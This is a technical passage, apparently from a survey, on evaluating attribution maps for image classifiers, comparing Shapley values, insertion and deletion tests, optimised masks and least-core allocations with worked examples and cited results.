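*Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* proves a general version of this. For any three or more features, we can divide the possible orders into at least two groups so that, whichever group we choose, we can alter any value function to put all its best orders in that group without changing its Shapley values. The paper attributes this to the linearity axiom, which gives many different value functions the same Shapley values. An image with n patches has 2^n − 1 interactions, and the Shapley value reduces them to n numbers.

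Weighting the contexts differently sometimes helps. On several tabular datasets, *WeightedSHAP* (2022) does this and recovers a model's predictions from fewer features than the Shapley order needs. But no choice of weights can produce the cat's best insertion order, which places the fur between the two ears. The ears have the same marginal effect in every context, so by the symmetry axiom every semivalue gives them the same score, and the fur cannot rank between them.

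An explanation that also scores pairs of patches avoids this conflict. It can give both ears equal scores and use the pair's score to show that the second ear adds nothing to the first. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025) evaluates such explanations with insertion and deletion curves, though for models that match images with text rather than for classifiers. In one of its examples, the model's output is higher with redundant parts masked than with the complete input.

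### When the Shapley order is the best one

If each patch has the same effect in every context, its Shapley value equals that effect, and inserting the patches with the largest effects first is best. Hama and colleagues show that this order is still best if the model score is an increasing function of the sum of these effects. Logistic regression, the standard example, adds up the evidence and converts the total into a probability with an S-shaped curve.

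The sigmoid curve creates interactions between patches even though their evidence is additive. Suppose the total evidence starts at 0 and each of two patches raises it by 2. The probability is 0.50 with neither patch, 0.88 with one and 0.98 with both, so the interaction is 0.98 − 0.88 − 0.88 + 0.50 = −0.28. The patches look redundant on the probability scale, but the Shapley order is still optimal.

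The proof has two steps:

1. If patch i contributes more to the sum than patch j, then adding i to any context gives a higher score than adding j. The Shapley value of i is therefore higher too.
2. If j comes immediately before i in some order, swapping them changes only the picture between the two steps, and its score rises. An order that cannot be improved in this way must follow the contributions, and so the Shapley values.

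This order is also best for deletion. If the increasing function is differentiable, integrated gradients produce the same order, because the function's slope multiplies every patch's contribution by the same positive factor.

The argument works for any model in which a patch that gives a higher score than another in one context never gives a lower score than it in a different context. The cat example breaks this condition, because in an empty picture an ear gives a score of 6 and the fur gives 2, but when the other ear is visible, the ear gives 6 and the fur gives 8.

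Image classifiers usually have many classes, and with three or more the condition can fail even if every logit is a plain sum. Suppose "dog" is the strongest rival to "cat" and "fox" comes second. A patch that rules out "dog" is worth more than one that rules out "fox", but it is worth less than the "fox" patch if another patch has already ruled out "dog".

The Shapley order can do well even when the condition isn't met. Hama and colleagues compared six attribution methods on house prices and particle-collision data, and KernelSHAP did best overall in their versions of the two tests. Integrated gradients did nearly as well and ran much faster.

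### The gap between the two removal curves

The Shapley order does better when we subtract the most-relevant-first area from the least-relevant-first area. Least-relevant-first removal keeps an interaction until its lowest-ranked patch disappears, and most-relevant-first removal keeps it only until its highest-ranked patch does. With first(T) for the position of the highest-ranked patch in T, the difference between the summed scores is

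gap = Σ_T (n + 1 − first(T) − last(T)) · d(T)

For the cat, the formula gives the same gaps as before: 2 for the Shapley order (A, B, C), 0 for (A, C, B) and −2 for (C, A, B). The Shapley order therefore has the largest gap, although it isn't the best for insertion.

One example proves no general rule, but the formula shows how far this one extends. For a pair of patches, first(T) + last(T) is just the sum of their two positions. The factor for the pair is then the average of the factors that its members have on their own, which amounts to splitting the interaction equally, as the Shapley value does. If no interaction involves more than two patches, it follows that

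gap = Σ_i (n + 1 − 2p_i) · φ_i

where p_i is the position of patch i and φ_i its Shapley value. The factor falls from one position to the next, so the gap is largest when the highest Shapley values come first.

Larger interactions can break the rule. Suppose patches W, X and Y add 30 only when all three are visible, and Z always adds 9. The Shapley values are 10, 10, 10 and 9. The Shapley order W, X, Y, Z has a gap of 3, but the order W, Z, X, Y has a gap of 9. Removing W loses the 30, so removing X or Y next doesn't change the score, but removing Z lowers it by 9.

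Hama and colleagues also showed that the gap averages zero over random orders, whatever the interactions are. The average insertion area does depend on the interactions. Negative ones raise it above the area under a straight line from the first score to the last, and positive ones lower it below that area. For the cat, the straight line gives a sum of 16, while the average random order gives 20. The Shapley order also gives 20, so on this picture it does no better at insertion than the average random order. An insertion result is hard to interpret without the random average for the same picture, because a picture full of redundant evidence gives good results for almost any map.

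### A benchmark with 25 patches

Blücher and colleagues used this gap, as the symmetric relevance gain, for a final comparison of methods on a ResNet-50. They divided each picture into only 25 patches so that the estimated Shapley values would converge. The test in the first column of the table filled removed patches by classical inpainting. The second column gives the gain over a random order for most-relevant-first removal alone, with a diffusion model as the replacement:

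| Map | Symmetric relevance gain | Most-relevant-first gain |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Shapley values, mean colour | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| LRP | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Removing one patch from the full picture | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Adding one patch to an empty picture | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.23 | 0.10 |

Adding a single patch and removing a single patch give the two extreme terms of the Shapley average. In the first column, the maps for these two terms and the Shapley values in the top row all used inpainting, so they differ mainly in their contexts. Averaging over contexts gave 0.47, compared with 0.33 and 0.25 for single contexts.

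Shapley values score best when they use the same replacement as the test, which explains some of their lead over LRP. With the worst match, the mean colour, their score falls from 0.47 to 0.40 and their lead from 0.12 to 0.05. Blücher and colleagues find it reassuring that Shapley values stay ahead even then.

The measure may also explain some of the lead, since the Shapley order maximises this gap when interactions involve at most two patches. That result does not apply exactly here, because the Shapley values are computed for the logarithm of the probability, while the test uses the probability itself. But in the second column, which uses only one of the two curves, LRP and the Shapley values differ by at most 0.01.

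The two single-context maps are also in the opposite order in the second column. Scoring each patch by adding it to an empty picture gives a slightly better removal order than scoring it by removing it from the full picture, even though the removal test starts from the full picture. The same reversal occurred for the cat.

### Choosing patches one at a time

With 25 patches, each patch covers a large part of an object, so much of the redundancy between neighbouring regions is hidden inside a patch. Sumiyasu and colleagues used 196 patches and a small vision transformer, ViT-T, and found a much larger difference in the opposite direction.

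Their method, MoXI, starts from an empty picture. At each step it tries every hidden patch and keeps the one that raises the model score most. After the first choice b₁, the score with a second patch b is

v({b₁, b}) = v({b₁}) + [v({b}) − v(∅)] + d({b₁, b})

The first term is the same for every candidate, so the best second patch is the one with the largest sum of its own effect and its interaction with b₁. The term in brackets, called a "self-context" Shapley value, is the patch's effect in an empty picture. For the cat, once ear A is visible, the other ear adds 6 − 6 = 0 and the fur adds 2 + 0 = 2. MoXI therefore picks the fur and produces the order A, C, B, which is the best insertion order.

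The experiment used 1,000 ImageNet pictures, one per class, that the network classified correctly, and hid patches by dropping their tokens. With only 4% of the patches visible, or about eight, the network classified 90% of the pictures correctly when MoXI chose the patches. Accuracy was 25% with the patches that had the highest Shapley values, 4% with those chosen by attention rollout (which combines the transformer's attention weights across layers), and 2% with those chosen by Grad-CAM. A version of MoXI that ignored interactions also did worse than the full method. Like the Shapley ranking, it often picked several patches with similar information.

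These results show that choosing the patches with the highest Shapley values is a poor way to find a small sufficient set. They are weaker evidence about whether the Shapley values are right, because MoXI selects patches by nearly the same quantity that the test measures. MoXI also builds separate orders for insertion and deletion, while each map has to use the same order for both.

Sampling noise may also account for part of the difference, since the Shapley estimates came from 200 samples. If a patch's effect on the log-odds varies between contexts with a standard deviation of 1, 200 independent draws leave a standard error of about 0.07. The average score of 196 patches would be that large only if the log-odds rose by about 14 over the whole picture. The highest scores will stand out from this noise more clearly than the average one, but the order of the rest could be quite unreliable.

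In the deletion test, removing the 10% of patches that MoXI chose lowered accuracy to 16%, compared with about 79% for Grad-CAM and attention rollout. Covering the chosen patches with fog or random noise instead of removing them gave a similar result, which suggests that their importance doesn't depend on one kind of masking.

MoXI's deletion order is not always the best one. For the cat, MoXI removes the fur first and gets a deletion sum of 12, while removing both ears first gives 10. MoXI chooses one patch at a time, so it misses evidence that disappears only when several patches are removed together.

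### Optimising the test directly

Insertion has the same problem. In the picture with patches W, X, Y and Z, a step-by-step search starts with Z, the only patch that adds anything by itself, and gets an insertion sum of 66. The Shapley order W, X, Y, Z gets 69 because it completes the group of W, X and Y one step earlier.

*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) shows that, under a monotonicity assumption, the order with the best area also contains the best set of patches of every size. This can hold only if each best set contains the next smaller one. That condition fails here because the best single patch is Z and the best three are W, X and Y. Finding a compact set of evidence may therefore require a different search from finding a ranking.

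Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, search for such a set first. They divide the picture into about 64 regions and sample many masks that each leave the same number of regions visible. The search keeps the masks with the highest model scores, makes the regions that recur in them more likely, and samples again. To obtain a full ranking, it orders the regions of the best mask, keeps the top part of that order and adds the remaining regions one at a time. These are the results for correctly classified ImageNet pictures, where CLIP is a network trained to match pictures with captions:

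| Search | Insertion, ResNet-101 | Deletion, ResNet-101 | Insertion, CLIP | Deletion, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One region at a time | 0.841 | 0.130 | 0.668 | 0.046 |
| Starting from the best mask | 0.848 | 0.142 | 0.685 | 0.072 |

Insertion scores improved slightly, but deletion scores got worse. The same happened for both networks on two other groups of ImageNet images, one of which the paper uses to study how to correct a wrong prediction. The search scores a mask only by the network's output when the mask is visible, so it can leave out the redundant evidence that a good deletion order removes early.

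In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) train a second network to produce attribution maps with both a small deletion area and a large insertion area. Ordinary training does not work well with sorting, because a slight change in the scores usually leaves their order unchanged and so provides no gradient. They therefore replace the strict order with a table of fractions, in which a region can be, say, 70% in first place and 30% in second. This makes the masks partly transparent and lets the training signal pass through them.

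Training on single pixels could teach the explainer to exploit fine patterns to which the classifier is vulnerable. To prevent this, they rank square regions instead, vary the size and position of the squares, and penalise isolated peaks in the map. These are the results for the predicted class on ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures, averaged over three replacements, for the vision transformer ViT-B/16:

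| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.186 | 0.554 | 0.25 |
| Metric-Driven Attributions | 0.156 | 0.611 | 13.6 |
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 1.2 |
| Trained explainer | 0.138 | 0.611 | 0.02 |
| Trained explainer, three more steps | 0.121 | 0.649 | 0.55 |

Metric-Driven Attributions also optimises the evaluation metrics, separately for each picture. TIS runs the transformer on subsets of its tokens and scores patches by the results. It does not optimise the metrics, yet it has better deletion and insertion values than Metric-Driven Attributions and a better insertion value than the trained explainer. The explainer leads on both tests only after three further training steps on the picture it is explaining. On a second transformer, ViT-B/32, TIS still leads slightly on insertion after those steps, at 0.609 against 0.608.

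A method trained on these metrics should do well on them, so its results are weak evidence that the map is faithful in any wider sense. Schinagl and colleagues acknowledge that insertion and deletion are proxies and depend on the replacement. They report that other evaluations, including ROAD and MAS, confirm the advantage, but ROAD and MAS are also ranking tests and share much of the training objective.

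### Reaching the same output by another route

Optimisation can also find pixels that raise the model's score through computations the network does not use for the original picture. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, call this pathway rerouting. To provoke it, they optimise five nested masks, which leave between 10% and 90% of the picture visible, to maximise the logit for each mask. A mask can blend any pixel with a plain colour in any proportion. The attribution map is the average of the five masks.

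They then check whether the map's insertion result depends on the network's usual computation, in three steps:

1. Run the network on the original picture and switch off channels in its last block of features, always choosing the one whose loss lowers the class probability most, until the probability has fallen by half.
2. Repeat the insertion test with the same channels switched off.
3. Divide the new insertion area by the old one.

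A low ratio means that the inserted pixels work through the channels that supported the original prediction. Switching off equally many random channels leaves a ratio of about 0.995, so the choice of channels matters. The results for ImageNet include a second optimised map, for which they blocked any update that would move an internal activation further from its value for the original picture:

| Map | Insertion, VGG16 | Deletion, VGG16 | Ratio, VGG16 | Insertion, ResNet-50 | Deletion, ResNet-50 | Ratio, ResNet-50 |
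|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.102 | 0.388 | 0.563 | 0.139 | 0.433 |
| RISE | 0.431 | 0.103 | 0.357 | 0.480 | 0.125 | 0.382 |
| Optimised freely | 0.729 | 0.185 | 0.793 | 0.849 | 0.207 | 0.822 |
| Optimised with blocked updates | 0.512 | 0.117 | 0.360 | 0.590 | 0.121 | 0.422 |

The freely optimised map has by far the best insertion result, but about four fifths of that result remains without the channels behind the original prediction. In a more direct test on a black picture, the free optimisation still produced the requested class for 95% of the targets on VGG16 and 97% on ResNet-50. A black picture contains no evidence for any class, so the patterns that the network recognises must come from the masks themselves.

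The freely optimised map had the worst deletion area of all the methods on both networks, which was some evidence of rerouting. But redundant evidence can also produce a poor deletion result, as with the order A, C, B, so a poor result doesn't establish rerouting. The black picture and the channel test are more specific to rerouting.

Zhang and McMillan also compare the network's internal activations during insertion with those for the original picture, though this comparison is less conclusive. On VGG16, the cosine similarity is only 0.34 for the freely optimised map, but it is even lower for integrated gradients, at 0.26. Integrated gradients also perform very poorly on insertion, so their low similarity may simply mean that the network does not yet recognise the object.

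The channel test also has limits. Every partly masked picture changes the network's activations, and no threshold separates harmless changes from misleading ones, so Zhang and McMillan use the ratio only to rank methods. On the transformer DeiT-Small, where they hid tokens instead of switching off channels, the ratio was 0.453 for the freely optimised map and 0.467 for AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers. This version of the test therefore could not identify the problematic map. They suggest that more realistic replacements might allow less rerouting.

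Patch-based searches are more constrained than masks that can blend every pixel separately. For example, MoXI can only keep or drop whole tokens, so it cannot create a pixel-level pattern on a black image. It can still select unusual combinations of patches that happen to produce a high score.

Shapley values also depend on masked images, and the network may process some of these in an unusual way. But the Shapley formula fixes the weight of every context in advance, so no search can select the contexts where this happens. RISE also averages over masks drawn without regard to their scores, and it had the lowest ratio in the main comparison on both networks.

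## When an average hides a change of sign

In an average over contexts, such as the Shapley value, effects of opposite sign can cancel. Suppose a picture of a cat has three patches, showing its head, its body and a lead, with these model scores for "cat":

| Visible patches | none | head | body | lead | head, body | head, lead | body, lead | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model score | 0 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 7 |

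The lead's effect changes sign, as in the earlier example of a lead beside a cat's face. It raises the score by 2 when the picture is otherwise empty and by 1 when only the head or only the body is present, but lowers it by 3 when both are present. Its Shapley value is (2 + 1 − 3)/3 = 0, the same as that of a patch the network ignores. *ConfoundingSHAP* (2026), which applies Shapley values to causal inference, notes the same ambiguity.

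Nagarajan and colleagues call regions like the lead contextual distractors. Let D be a region of one or more patches, and C the rest of the picture. D is a contextual distractor of strength γ > 0 if

v(N) − v(C) ≤ −γ

so the lead is one with γ = 3. The definition depends on the class, since the same lead may support "dog". It allows any effect in sparser contexts, but an average is most misleading when the region helps there.

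Because the definition uses only one context, occluding the whole region once is enough to detect a distractor. Nagarajan and colleagues object to relying on large contexts alone, because this hides any help the region gives in smaller ones. They use the least core instead, which takes all coalitions into account without averaging over them.

### Keeping the largest shortfall small

An allocation divides the total score v(N) among the patches, with a share x_i for each (taking v(∅) as 0). A coalition's shortfall is its own score minus the sum of its members' shares. The least core consists of the allocations whose largest shortfall is as small as possible. They solve a linear programme, which minimises ε ≥ 0 subject to

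Σ_{i∈N} x_i = v(N)

Σ_{i∈S} x_i ≥ v(S) − ε for every coalition S

The smallest possible ε is written ε*. Shares can be negative, which *Stability Bands for Feature Attribution* (2026) considers legitimate in attribution.

Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *If You Like Shapley Then You'll Love the Core*, were the first to use the least core to explain machine-learning models. Their motivation is partly economic, because people who could earn more as a separate group have a reason to leave. That reason doesn't apply to image patches, so for a picture the least core makes more sense as a limit on how far the credit given to any group of patches falls below the score the group produces alone.

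For the cat with a lead, the three pairs of patches determine the answer. Their scores are 10, 6 and 6, and each patch belongs to two pairs. Adding the three constraints gives 2 × 7 ≥ 22 − 3ε, so ε is at least 8/3. Only one allocation reaches this value, with 11/3 each for the head and the body and −1/3 for the lead:

| Coalition | Model score | Sum of Shapley values | Shortfall | Sum of least-core shares | Shortfall |
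|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head (or body) | 5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 3.67 | 1.33 |
| Lead | 2 | 0 | 2 | −0.33 | 2.33 |
| Head and body | 10 | 7 | 3 | 7.33 | 2.67 |
| Head (or body) and lead | 6 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.33 | 2.67 |

The lead's share is negative because the head and body together score higher without the lead than the whole picture does. Both maps rank the lead last, so every ranking test gives them the same result. Only a test that uses the sign or size of the scores can distinguish the two maps.

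In the earlier picture with two ears and some fur, the least core and the Shapley value both give each ear 3 and the fur 2, so redundancy alone does not necessarily make the two methods differ.

### A lower bound on the gap

Nagarajan and colleagues prove a lower bound on the difference between a distractor's semivalue and its least-core share. They treat D as a single feature. Let r_j be its average effect over contexts of j patches, w_j the weight of that context size, and m the number of patches in C. The argument has two steps:

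1. The shares in C add up to at least v(C) − ε*, so D's share is at most v(N) − v(C) + ε*, which is r_m + ε*.
2. The semivalue φ_D is the weighted average of r_0, …, r_m.

Subtracting gives

φ_D − x(D) ≥ Σ_j w_j (r_j − r_m) − ε*

for every allocation in the least core. For the lead, the Shapley value exceeds the effect in the full picture by 0 − (−3) = 3. Subtracting 8/3 leaves 1/3, which is exactly the gap. If ε* is large, however, the bound can be negative and guarantee nothing.

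The theorem also assumes that the average effect never rises as contexts grow: r_0 ≥ r_1 ≥ … ≥ r_m. The bound above holds without this assumption, but the assumption leads to a simpler condition. If r_k is still above β at some context size k, the gap is at least δ whenever the share of weight on contexts larger than k is no more than

1 − (ε* + δ) / (β + γ)

The gap is therefore easier to guarantee when the region's effect changes greatly between small and large contexts, and when the semivalue gives large contexts little weight.

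Under the same assumption, moving weight towards larger contexts can only lower the semivalue. The lead scores 1.4 with Beta Shapley (4, 1), which favours small contexts, and −1.6 with Beta Shapley (1, 4), which favours large ones. The second score is well below the least core's −1/3. A semivalue can therefore also give a distractor a negative score, but only if the experimenter chooses weights that allow it.

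### A red marker that suggests a dog

Nagarajan and colleagues deliberately created a distractor when they trained a ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 to distinguish cats, dogs and birds. They added a red marker to every dog picture and to 30% of the cat pictures, so the marker became evidence for "dog". They then explained the "cat" logit on correctly classified cat pictures that had the marker, using a grid of 8 × 8 patches.

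For each picture, they sampled 2,000 contexts in which every patch outside the marker had an even chance of being visible. They kept 100 pictures per network in which the marker raised the logit, on average, in the lowest-scoring fifth of the contexts and lowered it in the highest-scoring fifth. The last three rows of the table give the average score of a marker patch, for the 74 and 80 pictures that had at least one patch mostly or substantially under the marker (40% or more of its area):

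| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Marker's effect in weak contexts | +0.351 | +0.917 |
| Marker's effect in strong contexts | −0.373 | −1.331 |
| Shapley value | 0.220 | 0.419 |
| Banzhaf value | 0.076 | 0.355 |
| Least-core share | 0.041 | −0.221 |

The Shapley value gives the marker more credit than the least core does on both networks. On ResNet-50, the Banzhaf value is almost as low as the least-core share, so most of the gap between the Shapley value and the least core seems to come from the weighting of context sizes, not from replacing an average with a worst case. On ViT-B/16, the Shapley and Banzhaf values are both far above the least-core share.

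The change of sign in the first two rows may be partly a statistical effect. The marker's effect is v(T ∪ D) − v(T), and the experimenters sorted contexts by v(T). After any disturbance, unusually high scores are likely to fall and unusually low ones to rise, so a region that only reshuffled the scores would also appear to help in weak contexts and hurt in strong ones.

A second experiment avoids this problem by varying how much of the picture is visible. It treats the marker as one feature and computes weighted Banzhaf values, for which every other patch is visible with probability p. These are the gaps between those values and the marker's least-core share:

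| Probability p | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.457 | 0.243 | 0.091 | −0.030 | −0.145 |
| ViT-B/16 | 1.742 | 1.208 | 0.610 | 0.132 | −0.093 |

The least-core share is the same in every column, so the decline comes entirely from the marker's average effect. That effect falls by 0.60 logits on ResNet-50 and 1.84 on ViT-B/16 as more of the cat becomes visible. This is good evidence for the pattern the theorem assumes, although the experimenters had selected these pictures for a change of sign.

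Kera, Yamauchi and Nagarajan (2026), in *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games*, repeated the attribution test on ResNet-50 without that selection. In 74 of their 100 pictures, adding the marker to the rest of the picture lowered the "cat" logit. The least core gave the marker a negative total in 57 of those 74, and the Shapley value did so in 28. In the other 26 pictures, the least core's total was wrongly negative in 10 and the Shapley value's in 3. Overall, the least core's sign matched the marker's effect in the complete picture in 73 pictures, compared with 51 for the Shapley value. Occluding the marker once would have given the right sign in every picture, but the experimenter would have needed to know where the marker was.

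### Fire on a stove and a flag on a pole

Nagarajan and colleagues also looked for distractors in ordinary photographs. They used the dataset from *Salient ImageNet* (2021), which marks the regions that activate particular units near the end of a network. For each unit, people had looked at a few pictures that strongly activated it and judged whether it responded to the main object or to something else.

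The candidate features were those that most of five annotators considered separate from the main object. Two other networks located each feature again from the annotators' descriptions. The pictures were divided into 7 × 7 patches, and hidden patches were replaced with the mean colour. A region counted as a distractor if it raised the class logit on average in the weaker 70% of sampled contexts and lowered it on average in the stronger 30%, with the expected sign in at least 60% of the contexts in each group. This left 354 regions for ResNet-50 and 108 for ViT-B/16.

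As controls, they chose 200 regions per network at random positions. These had similar sizes and a clear effect on the logit, but did not meet the criterion for a change of sign. The table gives the average total score of a region:

| Network and regions | Shapley value | Least core | Regions where Shapley is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, distractors | 2.338 | 1.262 | 82.5% |
| ResNet-50, controls | 0.614 | 0.838 | 33.1% |
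| ViT-B/16, distractors | 2.177 | 1.645 | 80.6% |
| ViT-B/16, controls | 1.810 | 1.959 | 40.5% |

The ResNet-50 results could also come from the tie-breaking rule. When several allocations were equally good, the experimenters chose the one with the smallest sum of squares, which favours even scores. Evening out the scores would by itself lower the distractors' high totals and raise the controls' low totals. It does not explain the ViT-B/16 results as easily, because there distractors have more credit than controls under the Shapley value but less under the least core.

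In one photograph, the distractor is the fire on a stove. Adding the fire to a sampled context lowers the "stove" logit from 9.00 to 7.80, yet the fire's Shapley total is 3.60 and its least-core total is 0.85. In another photograph, a US flag lowers the "flagpole" logit from 9.87 to 7.05 in one strong context, yet its totals are 3.76 and 1.77. The least-core totals are smaller than the Shapley totals, but they are still positive, so they do not show that the fire and the flag can be harmful. The average least-core total for distractors is also positive on both networks. The selection criterion differs from the formal definition because it tests a range of strong contexts instead of the complete image.

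The fire's high Shapley total is correct. The fire raises the "stove" logit considerably on average across the contexts, and anyone checking whether the network relies on a shortcut would want to know that. The total is misleading only if we read it as the fire's effect in the complete photograph.

Nagarajan and colleagues wrote in the abstract of an earlier workshop version that the least core gives distractors "more appropriate attribution". In the full paper, they more cautiously call the least core complementary and suggest that a large gap between the two methods may indicate a shortcut. Their plots of a region's effect against the strength of the context are more direct because they show where the effect changes sign, and they need no linear programme.

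### Many allocations with the same shortfall

The value ε* is unique, but the allocation that achieves it often is not. Kera and colleagues illustrate this with four useful features, which add 6, 8, 12 and 14, and two distractors, which add 5 each. The four useful features earn a bonus of 60 when all are present, but only if neither distractor is. The full score is therefore 50, while the useful features alone score 100. The table compares the Shapley values with three least-core allocations:

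| Feature | Shapley | Solver's first solution | Smallest norm | Nucleolus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful, adds 6 | 7 | 6 | 17.5 | 13.5 |
| Useful, adds 8 | 9 | 8 | 17.5 | 15.5 |
| Useful, adds 12 | 13 | 12 | 17.5 | 19.5 |
| Useful, adds 14 | 15 | 44 | 17.5 | 21.5 |
| First distractor | 3 | 5 | −10 | −10 |
| Second distractor | 3 | −25 | −10 | −10 |
| Largest shortfall | 56 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The solver's first solution gives the two distractors very different shares, although they are interchangeable. The smallest-norm allocation gives the distractors equal shares, but it also removes the differences between the four useful features. The nucleolus minimises the largest shortfall, then the second largest, and so on until only one allocation remains. Here it preserves the differences between the useful features.

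The smallest-norm choice has some theoretical support. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* proves that this choice satisfies efficiency, equal treatment of equivalent features and several other axioms, but not linearity. Yan and Procaccia see little reason to require linearity of importance scores, because an experimenter who wants one score for a whole test set can define a single value function for that set.

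They also state that this allocation equals the Shapley value when features only reinforce one another, but a small example contradicts this. Suppose patches A and B add 6 only when both are visible, and C adds another 6 only when A and B are both visible. The Shapley values are 5, 5 and 2, while the smallest-norm allocation gives each patch 4, and neither allocation leaves a shortfall. *Stability Bands for Feature Attribution* gives the standard theorem, which is only that the Shapley value is one of the allocations without a shortfall when features only reinforce one another.

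Computing the nucleolus is slow, so Kera and colleagues propose an approximation, the entropic least core. It replaces the largest shortfall with the smooth quantity

η log Σ_S exp(shortfall of S / η)

For every η > 0, exactly one allocation minimises this sum. As η approaches 0, that allocation approaches the nucleolus, but this is guaranteed only if the sum covers every coalition. With 16 features, the approximation took about 5 seconds, while the exact runs that finished within an hour averaged 36 minutes. The largest test that used all coalitions had 24 features, whereas a 7 × 7 grid has 49 patches and about 6 × 10^14 coalitions.

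### Coalitions missing from the sample

For photographs, Nagarajan and colleagues therefore solved the linear programme with only a sample of the constraints. In the marker experiment, they drew 6,400 of the 2^64 coalitions by giving each patch a 50% chance of being visible, and added the pictures with no patches and all patches visible.

This sample almost certainly omits the coalition of all patches except the marker. The gap theorem depends on that coalition's constraint, so its guarantee does not cover the computed shares. A typical sampled coalition has about 32 visible patches, so the low marker scores must come from contexts of roughly that size, which also dominate the Banzhaf value.

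Yan and Procaccia prove that sampling gives a weaker guarantee. With n features, sampling on the order of (n + log(1/Δ))/δ² coalitions ensures, with probability at least 1 − Δ, that at most a fraction δ of coalitions have a shortfall above ε*. This fraction is measured under the distribution the experimenter samples from. If each patch has an even chance of being visible, nearly complete images are so rare that all of them could have shortfalls above ε* and the guarantee would still hold.

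Kera and colleagues measured how much sampling matters in 60 artificial games with 10 or 14 features. The table shows the average precision with which each method identified the distractors, where 1 is perfect:

| Coalitions used | Shapley | Least core, smallest norm | Entropic least core |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.794 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 50% | 0.689 | 0.967 | 0.967 |
| 10% | 0.546 | 0.879 | 0.860 |

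Both least-core methods still identified useful features with a precision of 0.98 in the smallest sample, so the loss is mainly in identifying distractors. That loss can be much larger when distractors rarely do harm. In games with 16 features, where the two distractors did harm only if all 14 useful features were present, a 10% sample reduced the smallest-norm method's precision for distractors from 1.000 to 0.096, the lowest possible value, which means the distractors received the two highest shares.

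These games contain distractors by design, so they show what the least core can find but not how often it helps on real data. Evidence from data valuation, where the players are training examples, is mixed. Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado (2023), in *[Re] If you like Shapley, then you’ll love the core*, repeated Yan and Procaccia's experiments and found the least core better than Shapley estimates at identifying the most valuable examples. Otherwise it did about as well or worse, and it was sensitive to how they measured a model's performance.

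*Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* (2024) recommends the least core for explanation and draws new coalitions throughout the optimisation. But according to Kera and colleagues, its method allows only non-negative shares, so it could not give a distractor a negative score.

### The largest shortfall as a test of a map

The same quantity can serve as an evaluation metric. For a map with scores x_i, it is

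ε(x) = max_S [ v(S) − Σ_{i∈S} x_i ]

and lower is better. Infidelity averages squared errors over many coalitions, while this metric uses only the coalition with the largest shortfall. Nagarajan and colleagues applied it to 100 ImageNet pictures and a ResNet-50, with 64 patches and 4,096 sampled coalitions. They rescaled the Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ maps so that the scores added up to v(N):

| Map | Average largest shortfall |
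|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.699 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.690 |
| Shapley values | 0.685 |
| Least core | 0.582 |

The least core scores best because it is constructed to minimise this quantity on the sampled coalitions. The other three differ by at most 0.014, and without a random or uniform map for comparison, it is hard to tell whether 0.69 is good.

The metric does expose a limitation of maps without negative scores, such as those from Grad-CAM. If a picture contains a distractor of strength γ, the rest of the picture scores at least γ more than the whole. When no patch has a negative score, the patches outside the distractor cannot have more credit than all the patches together, so the largest shortfall is at least γ. For the cat with a lead, the largest shortfall of any such map is at least 3.

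Because the metric and the least core both depend on the worst coalition, a single odd picture can also distort them. Masked pictures are unfamiliar to a classifier, and one may get a high score for no good reason. Suppose the head alone scored 9 instead of 5. The smallest possible shortfall would rise from 8/3 to 4, and the least core would allow the lead any share from −2 to +1. The smallest-norm choice would be +1, so one unusual score would make the distractor look helpful. The lead's Shapley value would change from 0 to −0.67, and in a picture with many patches one coalition would affect that value far less.

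## Tests in which the relevant pixels are known in advance

Ranking tests, Shapley values and the least core all rely on a network's scores for pictures with missing patches, and some of those scores may be arbitrary. Experimenters can instead arrange the picture, the training data or the network so that they know which pixels matter before running any attribution method. The simplest such tests use the object's outline as the correct answer.

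### Comparing a map with the object's outline

In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest-scoring pixel lies on the object. The original version also accepts misses of up to 15 pixels, but Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026), in *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, drop this tolerance because it favours coarse maps. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) combines the game with two tests that use more of the ranking. Top-K intersection measures how much the K highest-scoring pixels overlap the object. Relevance rank accuracy sets K to the number of pixels in the object and measures the fraction of the top K that fall on it. The energy-based pointing game uses the scores themselves. It divides the sum of the positive scores inside a box around the object by the sum of all positive scores.

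An outline shows where the object is, but the network may rely on something else, like the water around a boat. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, give the example of X-rays in which every picture with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom. If the classifier learns to rely on the cross, every one of these tests will fail a faithful map and pass an unfaithful one that marks the tumour.

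A map can also score fairly well without using any information about the network. Danese and colleagues used VisA, a collection of photographs of industrial products with outlined defects, and measured the AUROC, which is the probability that a random pixel on the defect scores higher than a random pixel near it. A map that gets brighter towards the centre of every picture reached 0.688, about the same as LIME's 0.656.

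Transforming the scores in a map can change the share of them inside the box, even if the order of the pixels stays the same. Suppose the object fills a box of 10 pixels in a picture of 100, and a map gives each pixel on the object a score of 3 and every other pixel a score of 1. The share is 30/120, or 0.25. Subtracting 1 from every score raises the share to 1, and squaring the original scores raises it to 0.5, but multiplying them by ten has no effect. None of these changes affects the pointing game or the two tests based on top pixels, because they depend only on the order.

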